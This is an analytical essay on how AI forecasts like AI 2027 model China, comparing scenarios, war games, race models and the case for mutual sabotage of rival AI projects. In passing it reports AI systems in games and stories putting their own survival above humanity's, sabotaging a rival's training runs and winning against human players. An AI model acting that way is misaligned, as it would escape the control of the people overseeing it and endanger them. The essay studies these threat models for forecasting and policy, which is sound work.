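Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the main forerunner of AI 2027. Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, sees China as a serious competitor that could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. But he portrays it as a single actor with a single goal, and uses it mainly to argue that American labs need better security and a government project.

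*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open models would fade. He expected the best methods to become closely held secrets, which would leave China dependent on theft. Instead, Chinese labs published some of the world's strongest open-weight models. He missed a choice that Chinese companies made for their own commercial reasons, which is easy to overlook when a scenario portrays China as a follower.

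Some scenarios put China in the lead instead of America, but that alone doesn't make their portrayal of Chinese politics more realistic. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China pulls ahead through its industrial strength. Its superintelligence sabotages American training runs, and Beijing doesn't back down when Washington threatens military strikes. One reader objected that the story exaggerates how easily an industrial lead becomes dominance, just as other scenarios exaggerate what America could do with a lead in AI.

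*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* instead describes a future in which TSMC's factories are destroyed. Both countries rush to build the world's largest chip foundry, which would take more than four years, while China pools its resources to overtake the United States. The delay is realistic, and it shows how much of AI 2027 depends on peace in Taiwan. But China again responds by merging everything into one national effort, which the real government hasn't done.

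Europe 2031's compute forecast includes China only as a share of total compute, rising to about 15% by 2031. This assumption comes from the AI Futures Project. Two scenarios that agree on China's share in 2031 may therefore be using the same source, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as independent estimates.

The AI Futures Project has moved from prediction towards advice. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported. The checklist matters even more for a proposal like this than for a prediction, because the proposal can work only if Beijing has a reason to take part and some body in China can enforce the delay.

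China specialists have mostly written assessments rather than stories with dated events, and no scenario of theirs is as well known as AI 2027. The Asia Society's report on Shanghai's AI conference is a useful comparison, though it has the much easier task of describing 2026 rather than predicting 2028. It concludes that American controls do hurt Chinese companies, but that these companies now adapt routinely, so further tightening gains Washington less and costs American firms revenue. It also finds that Chinese labs increasingly earn their money abroad, because few customers in China pay for text models. In this account, companies have their own motives, and their choices change what an American policy can achieve.

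| Work | What China wants | Who decides | Tools | Delays | Effect on American choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | To catch up, later to survive | One leader, with hawks and doves | Substitution, espionage, failed bargaining, late information controls | About a year to merge the labs | Large, but only from theft and closeness |
| *Situational Awareness* | To win the race | The Party as a single actor | Fast building, espionage | A few years | Large, as a reason for a government project |
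| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | To lead through industry | Partly its superintelligence | Industry, sabotage | Several years of growth | Washington threatens strikes |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | To overtake America | A pooled national effort | Substitution | Over four years for a foundry | Both countries rush to build chip factories |
| Europe 2031's compute forecast | Not modelled | Not modelled | Growth in compute | Gradual, to 2031 | Not modelled |
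| Asia Society's assessment | Independence, customers abroad | Labs, chipmakers and officials | Substitution, open models | Years of adjustment | Tighter controls achieve less |

### Rewriting August 2027

August 2027 is the best month in AI 2027 for testing whether the scenario's omissions matter. That month, the White House tightens its chip controls, Beijing discusses Taiwan and another theft, and Beijing's arms control overtures fail. In the version below, China also uses the tools it has used in reality, while everything else stays the same, including DeepCent's two-month lag.

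**August.** Within two weeks, MOFCOM stops approving magnet exports to American buyers. It warns Japan and the Netherlands that it will cut them off too if they copy the new American rule. The NDRC wants to let in all the foreign chips Beijing had been holding back. Huawei objects because it would lose customers, but this time it is overruled. DeepCent gets some extra computing power within weeks, whereas new Chinese chips would take about eight months to arrive.

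In September, the first American car plants stop work. OpenBrain's data centres keep running, so Agent-4 arrives on schedule. Carmakers and the governors of their states press the White House for a deal. Chinese negotiators reply that magnets and AI have to be part of the same talks. This ties the arms control proposal, which American diplomats ignored in the original scenario, to the magnets the President needs.

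In October, the memo about Agent-4 still leaks and the committee meets. The original vote to continue was 6–4, so it would reverse if two members changed sides. The best argument for continuing was that a pause would give DeepCent the lead. That argument is weaker if American and Chinese officials are already meeting and could discuss a pause on both sides.

The General Secretary's November offer of a pause now follows from earlier events. In one possible bargain, both sides would stop training more capable models for 90 days, China would supply magnets, and the United States would delay its new chip rule. Neither side could fully check that the other was complying, so both would probably keep preparing to resume training.

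The rewrite barely changes who is ahead, since DeepCent can't get enough chips before the end of the year. But it probably raises the chance that the two governments stop for a while before Agent-4 designs its successor, perhaps from about 5% to 15%.

The pressure could also fail. A president who believes that superintelligence is months away may accept closed car plants, which he wouldn't do in an ordinary trade dispute. He might then seize the remaining magnets for the military, give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres, and treat the Chinese offer as proof that Beijing is desperate. In that case the story ends as it did originally, but with a worse recession and angrier allies.

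## Testing a forecast with war games and race models

In a written scenario, the writers decide what every government does. In a war game, different people play the governments, so one side can surprise another. Formal race models reduce each government to a few numbers, which makes the reasoning easy to check. Both war games and race models can expose gaps in a forecast of China's behaviour. But they are poor evidence of how likely a particular Chinese response is, mostly because their designers decide in advance what China wants or can do.

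### How a tabletop exercise runs

A tabletop exercise is a war game that people play mainly by talking. The organisers describe an opening crisis and give each player or team a role, such as the American president, China's leadership or the head of an AI company. Each turn covers weeks or months of imagined time. Teams bargain, announce some moves and pass others secretly to an umpire, who uses judgement, written rules or dice to decide what happens. Each team then learns only what it could plausibly know.

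The umpire's rules affect which moves the China team can make. In a free-form game, the team can stop exporting magnets if one of its players thinks of it, but in a game with a fixed list of moves, it can do so only if the designers included that option.

The AI Futures Project's game is close to free-form. Adler's *A Crisis Simulation Changed How I Think About AI Risk* describes a session with about a dozen players and 30-minute rounds that each covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. AI progress followed the pace of AI 2027, which ruled out a scenario where superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was still a decade away.

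### What the published games found

Intelligence Rising is one of the oldest games about AI rivalry. It began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gained firmer rules in 2019. Its facilitators had run 43 sessions by July 2024. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a session usually takes four to five hours and has four teams, which play governments and companies such as DeepSeek. The developers found that teams playing companies generally start to race and neglect safety while promising it to governments. Teams playing governments sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying its AI when they think they are losing.

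The players' use of force is a serious warning because they chose it. The race resulted more from the game's design, which has every team trying to develop radically transformative AI. That design doesn't cover a China that mainly wants AI in its factories. Players also don't need to know Chinese policy. In one session, a single person whose experience was with the game itself played China and spent heavily on secret moves.

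The research institute RAND has run far more exercises, but in its main series nobody plays China. RAND says participants act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, with more than 1,400 player-hours. Sessions last two hours, so each had about 13 players on average. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

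*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. Players learn from an intelligence report that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

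The six runs of Two Moonshots can help to forecast Washington's behaviour. They provide no evidence about Beijing's, because the designers scripted China's only decision, to launch such a programme, before play began.

In other exercises somebody does act for China, with varying knowledge of the country:

- In a 2024 game about Taiwan, National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), Americans played China. The team was more willing to act aggressively when an AI system made the American decisions, apparently because that system seemed set on avoiding confrontation. The institute acknowledged possible mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent thinks as you do.
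- In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) included China among the roles and a possible Chinese AGI among the events. Its main published lesson was that existing crisis plans may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats, which is a finding about crisis management and not about Beijing.
- In autumn 2025 Stanford's Hoover Institution had congressional staff and China specialists play Chinese military leaders, according to a participant's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players had better knowledge of China than most, but the script had already brought the two countries to the brink of war.

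On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a war game in which an AI agent played China against members of Congress. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. *Red Kraken* describes the game, which was set in a Taiwan crisis in 2027. Each side spread tokens over ten targets for cyberattack and needed three more tokens than its opponent on a target to win it. The Americans defended widely, while the agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for three to five days, and then moved to the commercial software that organises shipping.

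CSIS concluded that a trained agent can imitate Beijing very effectively, but the rules of the game explain much of the result. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. The attacker needs five to win a target, so it can win four, while the defender wins none. Any attacker that can see a thin defence and concentrate its tokens will do well, whether or not it resembles China. The agent also could not offer talks, withhold minerals or do nothing.

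The AI Futures Project has used war games to test what happens when one government is more capable, and more frightened of AI, than the designers expect. When that government was American, it proposed a pause, China accepted, and the human players won easily. The AIs won when the Chinese government played this role. Washington could refuse a proposal from China because it could win the race instead, and even Brazil was afraid to oppose the Americans by supporting Beijing. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build chips or alliances. Daniel Kokotajlo thought afterwards that China could have played more aggressively.

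One player in the war game concluded that China had nothing to offer a determined Washington, but in 2025 pressure over rare earths helped Beijing get an American restriction suspended. Although that pressure might fail against a president who expects superintelligence within months, it still belongs in the game. A second session in which China used it early would be more informative than another run with the same moves.

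| Exercise | Who acted for China | What China could do | What shaped the result most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | One team | Research, policy, force, secret moves | Everyone seeks transformative AI |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | Nobody | Nothing after the scripted report | Players' beliefs about AGI |
| AI Futures Project | A participant | Anything the umpire accepts | Fast AI progress, a late start |
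| National Security Institute | Americans | Military moves around Taiwan | Players' guesses about Chinese thinking |
| CSIS | An AI agent | Cyberattacks on ten targets | The token rule |

Games and scenarios can also share assumptions. *AI 2027: What Superintelligence Looks Like*, the forum post that introduced the AI 2027 scenario, lists war games among the scenario's influences, and the AI Futures Project's game now uses the scenario's pace. Agreement between the game and the scenario is therefore weak support for either.

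### Models of a race

Formal models have no human players, so they avoid the problem of amateurs. The best-known model of an AI race is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

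How much safety the leader chooses depends on its lead, Δ, and on the teams' enmity, e. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The follower can therefore expect s(1 − e) if it stays behind.
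2. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can then expect about s − Δ.
3. It stays behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which is true when s is no more than Δ ÷ e.
4. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or full safety if the lead is larger than e. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ ÷ e.

The table converts this into months by assuming that full precautions would delay a lab by a year.

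| American lead | Disaster if enmity is 0.4 | Disaster if enmity is 0.8 | Disaster if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 58% | 79% | 83% |
| 4 months | 17% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 months | 0% | 17% | 33% |

These figures are far too high to be forecasts, because the model treats an AI built without precautions as certain to cause a disaster. Comparing them is more useful. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, which is an argument for chip controls, but controls may also make the two governments more hostile to each other. If controls lengthened the lead from eight months to ten and raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the model's chance of disaster would stay at 17%.

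Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, since a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that ambiguity in the period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. The two claims are compatible, because better information about a rival could make an AI accident more likely and a war less likely.

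Later models let governments choose whether to race at all. In one published by RAND, each side weighs the advantage of being first against shared dangers such as uncontrolled AI. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

A simple race model shows how the perceived danger of racing can determine whether two countries race. Suppose that a country that races alone gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. Each country that races also adds a danger that takes 4 points from both. If its rival holds back, a country gets 10 − 4 = 6 points by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets −8 by racing and −14 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get −8 each, although both could have had 0 by holding back. If their leaders came to believe that the danger added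 by each racing country took 12 points from both, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

All these models leave out most of what China has done. In the 2013 model the lead is fixed, so nobody can steal an AI model or copy its outputs, and no government can stop the other's car factories to win a concession. Each country or team also acts as one, whereas Huawei and the Chinese labs want different things from chip controls. The assumption that everyone wants to be first may be wrong too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that Washington should avoid provoking it into doing so.

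### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

A country that is losing a race could also try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this the centre of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, at first with covert cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. The rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, and either could be fatal to a state that did nothing. Since each government knows it would be sabotaged, none should dare to bid openly for superintelligence.

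Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence took deliberate work to maintain, including a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. They want governments to do similar work on AI by making clear which acts lead to which reprisals, improving their ability to disable a project without bombs, and developing ways to verify that a project keeps within agreed limits.

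*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up with mutual threats of sabotage by default, but only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and reach them. Critics doubt that either condition would hold.

The most serious objection is that a rival's progress in AI is hard to detect. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about whether a model already on sale was two or eight months behind, and a secret model would be harder to judge.

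The same RAND essay points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A saboteur would need to hit far fewer targets to interrupt one training run, but the developer might resume the work elsewhere. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a programme than to end it.

The third difficulty is escalation. Bombs on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers, and even a cyberattack might look like preparation for one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also objects that deterrence works only if both governments believe that superintelligence is near and decisive, and that the balance would probably be temporary.

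Other RAND research also finds that beliefs matter most. A RAND paper on preventive attack, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive, lasting military advantages. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a formal model. When he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, the two sides can have reasons to cooperate on limiting the spread of AGI.

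The threat could come from either country. China is behind in late 2026, so it has more reason to fear an American breakthrough. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) has urged Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

### When sabotage pays

Sabotage pays if the chance of success multiplied by the loss it avoids is greater than the expected cost of retaliation. The loss avoided depends on how likely the rival is to succeed if left alone:

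chance that sabotage works × chance that the rival would succeed × loss if it does > expected cost of retaliation

In this example, a Chinese leader would count an American superintelligence as a loss of 100 points. The planned cyberattack has a 30% chance of working. There is a 60% chance that Washington retaliates, which would be a loss of 10 points for China, so the expected loss from retaliation is 6 points. Two of the cases below add a 1% chance of nuclear war, which counts as a loss of 1,000 points and raises the expected loss by 10.

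| Belief about the American project | Chance it would succeed | Chance sabotage works | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years away | 5% | 30% | 1.5 | 6 | No |
| Close | 40% | 30% | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| Close, but able to resume at other sites | 40% | 5% | 2 | 6 | No |
| Close, with a risk of nuclear war | 40% | 30% | 12 | 16 | No |
| Almost certain, with a risk of nuclear war | 90% | 30% | 27 | 16 | Yes |

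Without the nuclear risk, the decision changes when the leader puts the chance of American success at 20%, because 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6. A single doubtful intelligence report can raise the leader's estimate above that threshold. Suppose the leader starts at 10%, and a spy then reports that the Americans are about to succeed. The spy sends such a report 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The leader's estimate should rise to (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%. Sabotage now appears worthwhile, even though the report is probably false.

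Sabotage would usually be less attractive than the calculation implies, because a successful attack may only delay the American project and so prevent only part of China's loss, and because China may achieve more at less risk through other responses, such as bargaining or theft. The calculation also assumes that Beijing thinks superintelligence would be decisive, which is doubtful given its slow approval of H200 imports. Evidence that Chinese leaders have come to see superintelligence as nearer and more decisive should therefore raise a forecaster's probability of sabotage much more than a higher American benchmark score does.

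### Using a game to improve a forecast

Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and a forecaster can use games in a similar way. Before play starts, the forecaster lists every Chinese move the forecast considers and which Chinese body would make it. The China team should include at least one person who has worked on Chinese policy. Having separate players for the Party leadership, MOFCOM and Huawei, instead of a single player for "China", would let them disagree.

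The team also needs to know all six of Beijing's tools, from substitution to bargaining. Repeating the session with the same opening and different players helps to separate one player's preferences from the incentives of the situation.

The most useful results of a war game are those the forecast left out. In the AI Futures Project's game with a frightened China, missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more valuable because its factories were the main source of replacements. If Taiwan's monthly output equalled 5% of the world's stock of computing power, for example, losing half the stock would raise that figure to 10%. A forecast that treats an attack on data centres and a crisis over Taiwan as separate events would miss this connection.

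If China attacks data centres in six out of ten sessions of a war game, that doesn't mean the probability of a real attack is 60%. The players know that the game ends that evening, their choices put no careers or cities at risk, and the umpire has decided how close superintelligence is. Running more sessions doesn't fix this, because each one repeats the same assumptions. The attack still belongs on the list of events to forecast, but its probability should come from past cases and current evidence about what Chinese leaders believe.
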